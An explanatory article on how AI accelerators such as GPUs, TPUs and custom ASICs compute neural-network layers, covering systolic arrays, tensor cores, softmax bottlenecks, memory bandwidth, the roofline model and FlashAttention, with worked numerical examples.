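# AI accelerator design: GPUs, TPUs and custom chips

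## What an AI accelerator computes and what it is made of

An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells and the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designs and rents out through its cloud. Amazon, AMD and some smaller companies make others. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI accelerator revenue.

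### The arithmetic of a layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up nearly all of the "parameters" that developers count when they state a model's size. One example in NVIDIA's documentation is a small layer with four inputs and eight outputs, which has 8 × 4 = 32 weights. To get one output, the chip multiplies each of the four inputs by its weight and adds the product to a running total. That takes four multiplications and four additions, so all eight outputs take 64 operations.

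This calculation is a matrix multiplication, with the weights as a table of eight rows and four columns and the inputs as a column of four. If the chip processes two examples together, the inputs form a table of four rows and two columns, and the number of operations doubles to 128. Multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix gives m × n results. Each result takes k multiplications and k additions, so the total is 2mkn operations, the same count as in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*. Here m is the number of outputs, k the number of inputs and n the number of examples processed at once. In a large model, each of these can run into the thousands. If all three are 8,192, a single matrix multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations.

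Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook How To Scale Your Model, counts seven multiplications by weight matrices in each transformer layer. Four are part of attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Three of these produce a query, a key and a value for each token, and the fourth converts the result back to a list of the original length. The other three multiplications in the layer form the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and in a typical model holds three quarters of the layer's weights.

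Attention also needs two multiplications that use no weights. The chip multiplies queries by keys, which gives a score for each pair of tokens, and then multiplies the scores by the values. This work grows with the square of the text's length, but in a model that represents each token with about 8,000 numbers, it takes more computation than the seven weight multiplications only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens.

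The remaining steps involve few operations but still take time. Softmax, for instance, turns attention scores into fractions that add up to one, which requires an exponential for each score. As matrix units got faster, softmax became a potential bottleneck, and NVIDIA quadrupled the rate of 16-bit exponentials per clock cycle between Blackwell, its previous GPU generation, and Rubin, the current one.

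### Training and inference

Training sets the weights by repeating one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The weight update then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

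The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two of the same size, one to compute the gradient for the layer's weights and one to compute the gradient for its inputs, which the previous layer needs. The forward pass takes two operations per weight per token, so training takes six. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that peak rate, which no real program sustains, one GPU would need about 50 years. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, which makes the links between the chips nearly as important as the chips themselves.

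Training also takes a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 64-layer model with a batch of 4 million tokens, which would need 84 terabytes to store all of them. Developers usually keep a fraction of the results and recompute the rest.

Inference means running a finished model with its weights fixed. For a language model it has two phases, which Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe as so different that operators often run them on separate servers. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the last. In the formula above, n is the length of the prompt during prefill, perhaps thousands, and falls to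 1 during decode. The chip still has to fetch every weight from memory in decode, but uses each one for only a single multiplication and addition, so memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic usually limits the speed.

Computing each new token also requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, which the chip stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 330 kilobytes per token. Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. The caches for four 128,000-token contexts therefore take up more memory than the weights.

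The usual way to reduce the waste in decode is to use a larger batch. Serving software groups the requests of many users and generates the next token for all of them in one pass, so each weight fetched is used for every request, and n becomes the number of requests. Batching doesn't save reads of the KV cache, because each request has its own.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts (MoE). In these models, a layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. It does as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-weight model, about 26 billion operations per token in the forward pass, but needs as much memory as a 47-billion-weight model because the next token may use any expert. DeepSeek-V3, a larger Chinese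 model, has 256 experts to choose from. When the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back. Ma and Patterson conclude that MoE helps training but makes inference harder because it increases the load on memory and on the links between chips.

### CPUs, GPUs and ASICs

Any processor can multiply matrices. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system, has from a few to a few hundred cores, and its designers devote much of the silicon to making each core run its own sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU, which began as a chip for drawing video-game graphics, applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. Recent GPUs also contain tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices directly.

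An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip for one class of work, and its designers leave out circuitry that the work does not need. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU as an ASIC for the matrix multiplication in neural networks. The TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of cells that pass numbers to their neighbours.

The difference between GPUs and ASICs is one of degree. Like GPUs, TPUs are programmable, and they run models written in PyTorch and JAX, two common programming frameworks. Ma and Patterson even call the main die of a GPU an ASIC, though the word is more commonly used in a narrower sense, for chips that are an alternative to GPUs. The introduction to *How to Scale Your Model* calls TPUs "inherently less flexible than GPUs" but notes that GPUs are rapidly changing to fill the same niche.

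### Inside one package

A chip, as buyers use the word, is usually a package of several pieces of silicon on a common base, with dense wiring between them. Each piece cut from a silicon wafer is called a die. NVIDIA counts twelve chips in the package of a Rubin GPU. *Vera Rubin*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), lists two large compute dies, eight stacks of memory and two small dies, or chiplets, that handle the connections to other chips.

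The compute dies do the arithmetic. A fast link between the two dies lets software treat them as one GPU with 224 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, each containing four tensor cores. The dies also hold a small amount of SRAM (static random-access memory), which stores each bit in a circuit of several transistors. SRAM is very fast and sits beside the arithmetic units, but it takes up a lot of area. On Blackwell, the largest shared block of SRAM holds 126 megabytes and each multiprocessor has another 256 kilobytes, according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*. The same generation carries up to 180 gigabytes of main memory, over a thousand times the capacity of that shared block.

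That main memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. It consists of DRAM, ordinary computer memory, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and so packs far more bits into the same area than on-chip memory does. Manufacturers stack the DRAM dies, twelve high in Rubin's case, and place the stacks next to the compute dies so that thousands of short wires can run between them. Rubin's eight stacks hold 288 gigabytes, enough for the weights of Llama 3 70B and the cache for three conversations of 128,000 tokens each. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would need seven such packages for its weights alone.

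NVIDIA said in July 2026 that Rubin could read data from HBM at up to 22 terabytes per second, but its current specification lists 19.2. Chu and colleagues had reported in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speeds NVIDIA wanted, and they expected early shipments to come in closer to 20.

Data from outside the package comes over slower links. NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in a rack, and a related link connects each pair of GPUs to a host processor, an 88-core CPU called Vera. The host runs the operating system, sends data to the GPUs and starts programs on them.

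| Where the data is | Capacity | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in the GPU's own package | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| HBM of the other 71 GPUs in the rack | about 20 TB | 3 TB/s per GPU |
| Memory of the host CPU | up to 1.5 TB for two GPUs | 1.8 TB/s per CPU |
| Other racks, over the network | no fixed limit | 0.45 TB/s per GPU |

### Process nodes and the reticle limit

The amount of circuitry that fits on a die depends on the size of the transistors and the maximum size of the die. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named, for example, "5 nm" or "3 nm". Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and generally use less energy per operation. The names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. *High-NA EUVL*, an article from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, reports that the critical metal wires of a 5 nm process repeat every 28 nanometres.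 Rubin uses a 3 nm process and has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than Blackwell, with the same layout of two compute dies and eight memory stacks.

The printing process limits the size of a die. Chipmakers project light onto the wafer through a mask, or reticle, that carries the circuit pattern. *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that the standard machine exposes a field of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so a die printed in one exposure cannot exceed 858 square millimetres, known as the reticle limit. Processors from NVIDIA and Google already measure about 800 square millimetres, according to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*. A designer who wants more silicon has to put several dies in a package, as NVIDIA does, which adds the cost of connecting them.

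Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect, so designers include spare units. The Vera CPU has 91 cores on the die, and NVIDIA needs 88 of them to work.

The newest printing machines, known as High NA, produce finer detail but expose only half the field, an area of 26 by 16.5 millimetres. A die of today's maximum size would need two exposures joined at a seam, which slows production and makes defects more likely. ASML (2026), the Dutch company that makes the machines, plans with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to restore the full field with larger masks, but does not expect these to be ready for production until 2033. TSMC intends to use High NA in volume from 2030. Until the larger masks are ready, designers who want the finer detail will have to accept either the seam or smaller dies, probably with more of them per package.

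### Three camps

NVIDIA and AMD sell programmable GPUs, accepting some overhead so that the chips can run whatever models come next. Google, Amazon and other cloud companies design matrix chips for the work in their own data centres and leave out much of what a GPU includes for other customers. Groq and Cerebras, two American start-ups, set out to avoid HBM by keeping the whole model in SRAM on the compute silicon. NVIDIA now combines two of these approaches by offering racks of Groq chips to work alongside its Rubin racks.

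Designers disagree about how programmable an accelerator should be, whether a model's weights belong in a small amount of very fast memory or a large amount of slower memory, how few bits are enough to represent a number, and whether the same chip should do both training and inference. Google has recently moved towards separate chips, with a TPU 8t for large-scale training and a TPU 8i for inference and the later stages of training. Most of these choices depend on a guess about how much models will change, because a new chip takes years to develop. *How to Scale Your Model* points out how costly Google's early bet on TPUs would have been if neural networks had not taken off, or had changed into something TPUs could not handle.

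## How chips multiply matrices

A general-purpose processor multiplies matrices one small step at a time, and preparing each step takes far more work than the arithmetic. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, reads the operands from its registers (small stores beside the arithmetic units), does the calculation and writes the result back. Slides from Stanford's parallel computing course, CS149 (2025), list further steps, such as translating the instruction's address and breaking the instruction into smaller internal ones. If each multiply-add has its own instruction, the processor repeats this routine about 550 billion times to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, even though the order of the steps never changes.

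### What an instruction costs

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally estimated that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands, whatever the instruction does. The arithmetic for a single 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules. A tensor-core instruction performs 64 multiply-adds with the same 30-picojoule overhead.

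| GPU instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| Tensor core, 16-bit | 64 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |

Dally's slide gives the overhead as 2,000% for the scalar instruction and 22% for the tensor core. The first figure is relative to the arithmetic, while the second seems to be a share of the total, so comparing them exaggerates the gap. Doing 64 multiply-adds still takes about 2,000 picojoules with scalar instructions, against 140 with one tensor-core instruction, a factor of 14.

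CPUs are less energy-efficient because they use energy to reorder instructions and predict which ones will come next. According to Dally's slides, one instruction on an Arm CPU uses 250 picojoules, of which a 16-bit integer addition accounts for 0.03 picojoules.

In a later talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that the overhead had fallen to about 11% in the GPUs NVIDIA was then shipping. If that is right, a rival that eliminated instruction overhead would save only about a ninth of the energy of a matrix instruction. But the estimate comes from NVIDIA, which has an interest in the answer, and it leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from more distant memory.

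### Systolic arrays

The TPU's designers took a more radical route and built a grid of arithmetic cells that needs almost no instructions. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson of Carnegie Mellon University worked out the idea in 1978. In *Systolic Arrays for (VLSI)*, Kung and Leiserson (1979) named the design after systole, the contraction of the heart, because data moves through the grid in regular pulses. Lavenier and colleagues, in *Advanced Systolic Design*, trace its forerunners to John von Neumann's cellular automata in the 1950s, but chips could not hold enough circuitry to make such grids practical until the late 1970s.

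Kung (1982), in *Why Systolic Architectures?*, explained the benefit of systolic arrays with a small calculation. If a chip receives 10 million bytes per second and needs two bytes for every operation, it can do at most 5 million operations per second, however fast its arithmetic is. To do better, it has to use each byte more than once. In a systolic array, a number read from memory passes from cell to cell, and each cell uses it in a calculation.

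Kung and Leiserson's own array for matrix multiplication was hexagonal, and both inputs and the result moved through it, so that only one cell in three was active at any time. Google's version keeps the weights still. Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs, on a grid of three by three cells. Each row of cells belongs to one input and each column to one output, and each cell holds one weight:

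| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Input 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right per clock cycle. Sums start at zero at the top and move one cell down per cycle. Suppose the first example, A, has the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

1. The first input, 1, enters the top row. The top-left cell multiplies it by 2 and passes the sum, 2, down.
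2. The second input, 2, enters the middle row. The cell there multiplies it by 1 and adds the 2 from above, which makes 4. Meanwhile the first input has moved right, and the top-middle cell computes 1 × 5 = 5.
3. The third input, 3, enters the bottom row. The cell there computes 3 × 4 + 4 = 16, which leaves the grid as output 1. The centre cell computes 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and the top-right cell computes 1 × 1 = 1.
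4. The bottom-middle cell computes 3 × 1 + 11 = 14, which is output 2. The cell at the right of the middle row computes 2 × 4 + 1 = 9.
5. The bottom-right cell computes 3 × 2 + 9 = 15, which is output 3.

Each cell multiplies the input from its left by its weight, adds the partial sum from above, and passes the input right and the new sum down. Cells don't need their own addresses or instructions. Each row of inputs must start one cycle after the row above so that every input meets the right partial sum.

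### Filling and draining

With one example, most of the grid is idle most of the time. The remedy is to send in more examples right behind the first. If B and C follow A at intervals of one cycle, the grid fills up and then drains:

| Cycle | Cells at work (of 9) | Outputs that leave the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 6 | A1 |
| 4 | 7 | A2, B1 |
| 5 | 6 | A3, B2, C1 |
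| 6 | 3 | B3, C2 |
| 7 | 1 | C3 |

The cells do 27 multiply-adds in seven cycles, out of a possible 63, so utilisation is 43%. *Cloud TPU* (Chao and Saeta, 2019), a tutorial by two Google engineers, works through the same case with the grid turned on its side and also gets seven cycles.

An n by n array takes b + 2(n − 1) cycles to process b examples, and does b cycles' worth of useful work in that time. On a 256 by 256 array, a batch of 256 on its own would reach 33% utilisation and a batch of 4,096 would reach 89%. In practice the loss is usually smaller, because the chip can start the next multiplication before the previous one has finished. According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, only the first multiplication in a sequence is delayed by filling the array.

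The delay from loading weights is harder to avoid. The first TPU needed 256 cycles to load a new set into its array. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google hid this delay by giving the array room for two sets, so that one could load while the other was in use. This hides the whole delay only if the array uses the current set for at least 256 cycles, which requires a batch of at least 256. A language model producing one token for one user would keep the array busy for one cycle in 256, even if the weights arrived from memory instantly.

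The first TPU, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, had an array of 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells and ran at 700 million cycles per second. When the array was full, each cell did one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak speed with 8-bit integers was 65,536 × 700 million × 2, or about 92 trillion operations per second. The array ran at a quarter of that speed when both numbers being multiplied were 16-bit.

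### Matrices that do not fit

Matrices are rarely the same size as the array, so the chip cuts a larger one into tiles and processes them one after another. If the last tiles only partly fill the array, the remaining cells do no useful work. Jouppi and colleagues give the example of a 600 by 600 weight matrix from one of Google's language networks, which a 256 by 256 array processes in nine tiles, three in each direction. They also modelled a 512 by 512 array, which needed only four tiles, but each took four times as long, so the total time rose from 18 to 32 microseconds. The larger array was slightly slower on average across Google's six main applications.

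The same calculation for other tile sizes shows that smaller tiles generally waste less, though it depends on how the numbers happen to divide:

| Side of tile | Tiles for a 600 × 600 matrix | Share of cells in use |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100 | 88% |
| 128 | 25 | 88% |
| 256 | 9 | 61% |
| 512 | 4 | 34% |

Google's second TPU had arrays of 128 by 128, and Trillium, the sixth generation, returned to 256 by 256. How To Scale Your Model points out that this quadruples the work per cycle but that developers need matrices twice as large in each dimension to take advantage of it. Llama 3 70B's keys, for instance, are lists of 128 numbers, so multiplying queries by keys leaves half the rows of a Trillium array empty.

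### Tensor cores

NVIDIA kept the GPU programmable and added a matrix instruction, which runs on units called tensor cores. The first tensor cores, in 2017, multiplied two 4 by 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added the product to a third matrix, using 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-adds. To multiply larger matrices, a program loops over small tiles like these and keeps a running total for each tile of the result.

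The tiles have since grown. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) lists shapes for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, that go up to 64 by 256 results, with each result taking 16 multiply-adds. An instruction of that size does 262,144 multiply-adds, about 4,000 times as many as the original.

Larger tiles also reuse each number more. A 4 by 4 multiplication reads 32 numbers for its 64 multiply-adds, or two for each number read. Hopper's largest tile shape reads 5,120 numbers and does about 51 multiply-adds for each. The first TPU used each input 256 times.

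As the tiles grew, NVIDIA had to change where the tensor cores get their data. At first, both matrices and the running totals were in registers, and the 32 threads of a group, called a warp, had to issue each instruction together. Hopper's tensor cores can read both matrices from shared memory, the SRAM inside each streaming multiprocessor, but still keep the totals in registers. Register space became a constraint, because 64 by 256 totals of four bytes each take up 64 kilobytes. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), attention programs on Hopper needed extra registers to run softmax alongside the tensor cores, which left fewer for large tiles.

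Blackwell therefore has a separate store for the totals, called tensor memory, with 256 kilobytes in each multiprocessor. A single thread can start a multiplication while the other threads do other work. *MpFA* (2026) explains how this lets attention programs run matrix multiplication and softmax as two overlapping stages. The tensor cores write scores into tensor memory, and the other units read them from there.

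### A few large arrays or many small units

A TPU v4 has eight arrays of 128 by 128 cells, while a Rubin GPU has 896 tensor cores. The GPU can use its tensor cores for many unrelated small multiplications, which helps when a model's matrices are small or oddly shaped. But tensor cores waste capacity too. The smallest Hopper shape is 64 by 8, so a single request fills at most one column in eight. On Blackwell, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that tiles of 64 by 64 used tensor memory best and that tiles below 32 by 32 left much of its bandwidth unused.

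The systolic array needs less control circuitry. On the first TPU, control circuits took up 2% of the die. Its instruction set had about a dozen instructions, and a single one could keep the array busy for thousands of cycles. In a TPU v4, one scalar core controls four arrays and a vector unit. *How To Scale Your Model* says this high ratio of compute to control makes the chip efficient but limits programs whose next step depends on the data. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* found in 2017, the year tensor cores first appeared, that systolic arrays packed multiply-add units more densely than GPUs did.

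On GPUs, much of the control work has moved to the programmers. Hopper introduced a unit that copies whole tiles into shared memory, so threads no longer have to copy the data piece by piece. *When and Why to Use TMA* (2026) compared the two methods on 324 matrix multiplications. The copying unit was typically 1.24 times as fast on Hopper and 2.12 times as fast on Blackwell. The gain was larger on Blackwell because the older method could not supply data fast enough for its tensor cores.

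Programs also have to reserve and release tensor memory explicitly, and it has only 512 columns. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that the fast version of part of the training code for Mamba-3, a language-model design that does not use standard attention, failed to compile because the compiler tried to reserve 544 columns. A bug report listed the fallback as 38.7 times slower, although it cited a different compiler error.

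### Softmax, normalisation and the vector units

Matrix units speed up only matrix multiplications. Most other steps run on vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. These steps include softmax and normalisation, which rescales each token's list of numbers to keep their typical size steady. Designers give vector units much less silicon because they do little of the arithmetic. In a TPU v4 core, the vector unit has 2,048 arithmetic units, compared with 65,536 cells in the four matrix arrays.

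The imbalance matters most in attention, where softmax comes between two matrix multiplications. GPUs usually compute attention with a program called FlashAttention, which works on one tile of scores at a time and keeps it on the chip. A tile of 128 queries by 128 keys needs 16,384 exponentials, one per score. *FLAMIA* (2026) calculates that a multiprocessor on a B200, a Blackwell GPU, takes 1,024 cycles to compute them, at 16 per cycle.

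If keys and values are lists of 128 numbers, each score also takes 128 multiply-adds to compute and another 128 to apply to the values, or 256 per exponential. At 16 exponentials per cycle, the two kinds of work take equal time when the tensor cores do 16 × 256 = 4,096 multiply-adds per cycle. A B200 multiprocessor reaches roughly that rate with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Above that rate, faster tensor cores only spend more time waiting for softmax. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) ran the forward pass of attention at most 2.13 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, although the tensor cores' peak rate is four times as high at 4 bits. Based on its measurements, the paper attributes the gap mainly to competition for tensor memory, which limited how much the stages could overlap.

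Programmers can reduce this bottleneck by processing softmax for one tile while the tensor cores work on another. They can also compute some of the exponentials with a short polynomial, which needs only multiplications and additions and so can run on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. The best mix depends on the hardware. The B300, a later version of Blackwell, computes exponentials twice as fast, and *FLAMIA* turns the polynomial off there for its 8-bit version because it no longer saves time.

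Rubin's throughput for 16-bit exponentials is four times Blackwell's, but its tensor cores also do twice as much per cycle, so exponentials speed up only twofold relative to matrix multiplication. For 32-bit exponentials there is no relative gain, because their throughput only doubles, according to an NVIDIA figure cited by Hu (2026) in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*. Google has made a similar adjustment in the TPU 8t. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, say that its vector unit is better matched to the matrix unit, so more of the softmax and normalisation can run during the multiplications.

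A bottleneck inside attention may slow the whole model only slightly. Hu substituted short polynomials for other functions that rely on the same special units as softmax. On Blackwell GPUs, this sped up complete training steps by 2.7% for a conventional model, where the change affected the feed-forward blocks, and by 8.0% for a mixture of experts. Hu also compared final loss with and without the polynomials, using one pair of training runs for each of four replacements. The loss with polynomials ranged from 0.107 lower to 0.079 higher.

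## Why memory bandwidth limits AI chips

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as numbers reach its arithmetic units. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the H200, a Hopper GPU with extra memory, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with an HBM bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second. If a program used each 16-bit number it read for only one multiply-add, the chip would run at about 0.5% of its peak speed.

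### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this comparison into a simple formula. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The fastest it can run is then:

attainable rate = the lesser of peak arithmetic rate and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Plotted against intensity, the limit slopes upwards and then goes flat, like a roof. The corner is called the ridge point, and its intensity equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth. A program below that intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up, while one above it is compute-bound and doesn't benefit from extra bandwidth.

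Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two AMD processors that fitted the same socket and had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one did arithmetic slightly more than four times as fast, so the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Programs with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the upgrade. The scientific programs in the paper had a median intensity of 0.6.

At 16 bits, the H200 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, and its memory bandwidth is 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is about 206 operations per byte. NVIDIA's table lists a 16-bit rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that is the sparse rate, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Using the sparse rate would double the ridge point.

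### How many requests keep the chip busy

Multiplying an m by k matrix of weights by inputs for n tokens takes 2mkn operations. At two bytes per number, the chip reads the weights and inputs and writes the results, which comes to 2(mk + kn + mn) bytes. The intensity is therefore mkn ÷ (mk + kn + mn). In decode, n is the number of requests in the batch and is usually far smaller than m and k, so the weights account for nearly all the traffic and the intensity is roughly n. With 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the H200's limits are:

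| Requests in the batch | Operations per byte | Share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 8.0 | 4% |
| 64 | 63 | 31% |
| 217 | 206 | 100% |

*All About Rooflines*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, does the same calculation for other chips and gets a threshold of 240 tokens for Google's TPU v5e and 298 for NVIDIA's H100. Switching to 8-bit numbers hardly changes the threshold, because the chip reads half as many bytes but also calculates twice as fast. Storing only the weights in 8 bits, while still calculating in 16, halves it.

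Mixtures of experts need much larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 experts, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average. The batch must contain about 6,600 tokens for each expert to get 206.

### The speed limit for one user

Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits, so it fits in the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 14.6 milliseconds at 4,800 gigabytes per second. This limits it to 69 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token would take only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit rate.

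Systems can generate tokens faster by reading fewer bytes per token or by reading from several chips at once. Eight H200s that each hold an eighth of the weights can generate at most about 550 tokens per second, compared with 274 for a single Rubin GPU. Another method is speculative decoding, in which a faster process guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. *The economics of speculative decoding* explains that wrong guesses add no time on a conventional model, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. In a mixture of experts, however, each extra token may require the chip to read additional experts.

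In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, with GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time. The two models are about the same size and needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length. The test ran on an Intel CPU with a batch size of one, where decode performs worst.

### Why batching does not help with the cache

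Every request has its own KV cache, so doubling the batch doubles both the arithmetic in attention and the bytes it needs, and the arithmetic intensity stays the same. In Llama 3 70B, eight queries share each key. A key of 128 16-bit numbers takes 256 bytes, and comparing it with eight queries takes 8 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 operations, or eight per byte. The ratio is the same for the values. This is far below a ridge point of 206 operations per byte, so attention during decode is memory-bound at any batch size.

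Eric Schreiber of the German company Aleph Alpha describes the weights as a fixed cost of each decode step, which the requests share, and the cache as a variable cost on top. Dividing the total bytes by the bandwidth gives the best possible speeds for one H200, with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache:

| Requests | Tokens of context in each | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
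|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 71 GB | 67 | 67 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 91 GB | 53 | 840 |
| 54 | 4,000 | 141 GB | 34 | 1,840 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 112 GB | 43 | 43 |

Batching 54 requests produces 27 times as many tokens as running one at a time, but each user waits about twice as long for each token. Memory can hold at most 54 requests, about a quarter of the number needed to keep the arithmetic units busy with the weights. With a batch of that size, the units work roughly 15% of the time. MatX's *Lifetime LLM cost* puts typical efficiency at about 10% in inference and 70% in training. MatX is a start-up that designs chips for language models, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but its inference figure is close to the 15% calculated here.

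### Prefill and training

In prefill, n is the length of the prompt. A prompt of 2,000 tokens gives the 8,192 by 8,192 multiplication an intensity of about 1,340, far above the ridge point, even if the chip serves only one user. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that prefill was compute-bound in every configuration of the benchmark it examines, even without batching of requests.

Training batches are larger still. A batch of 4 million tokens spread over 1,000 chips gives each chip 4,000 tokens. More bandwidth would do little to speed up these multiplications. Even then, according to How To Scale Your Model, by Google engineers, the H100 and B200 usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak rate, and TPUs about 95%.

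The smaller steps between the multiplications are often memory-bound even in training. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* gives the example of normalisation, which reads and writes a lot of data and does little arithmetic on each number. Programmers can avoid some of this traffic by fusing kernels, which means combining several steps into one program that keeps intermediate results on the chip.

### FlashAttention

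FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-known fused kernel. Suppose a text has 8,192 tokens, and each query, key and value is a list of 128 16-bit numbers. A set of attention scores, with one score for each pair of tokens, takes up 134 megabytes. A simple program writes the scores to HBM, reads them back for softmax, writes the resulting fractions and reads those back to multiply them by the values. These four transfers move 537 megabytes, while the queries, keys, values and final results total only 8.4 megabytes.

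The two matrix multiplications take 34 billion operations, so the simple program has an intensity of about 63 operations per byte and can use at most 31% of an H200's peak. If the chip keeps the scores in on-chip memory and reads each query, key and value from HBM only once, the intensity is about 4,100.

Softmax makes this harder because each fraction depends on the sum over a whole row of scores. For each query, FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest score so far, a running sum of the exponentials and a running weighted sum of the values. When a new tile contains a larger score, it rescales both sums. At the end, it divides the weighted sum by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the same answer as the simple method apart from rounding.

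*Training Optimizations* reports that the original version ran two to four times as fast as optimised alternatives, and that its memory use grew in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of that length. It still reached only 25–40% of the peak arithmetic rate, so moving less data was not enough on its own. *Request Compute, Memory, and Latency Bottlenecks* explains that the version for Hopper assigns some warps to loading data while others calculate.

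Decode benefits much less because each request has only one new query row, so the scores are small, and the chip still has to read the whole cache.

### What the roofline leaves out

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the chip can move data and calculate at the same time without either delaying the other (slides from ATPESC 2026, a supercomputing course run by Argonne National Laboratory). If the two do not overlap at all, the program takes up to twice as long.

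The basic version also covers only one chip's memory. How To Scale Your Model extends it to the network with an example in which two TPUs each multiply half of the inputs by half of the weights, then exchange partial sums. Over a link of 45 gigabytes per second in each direction, the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the layer has more than 8,755 inputs. A larger batch does not change this threshold, because it increases the arithmetic and the data exchanged by the same factor.

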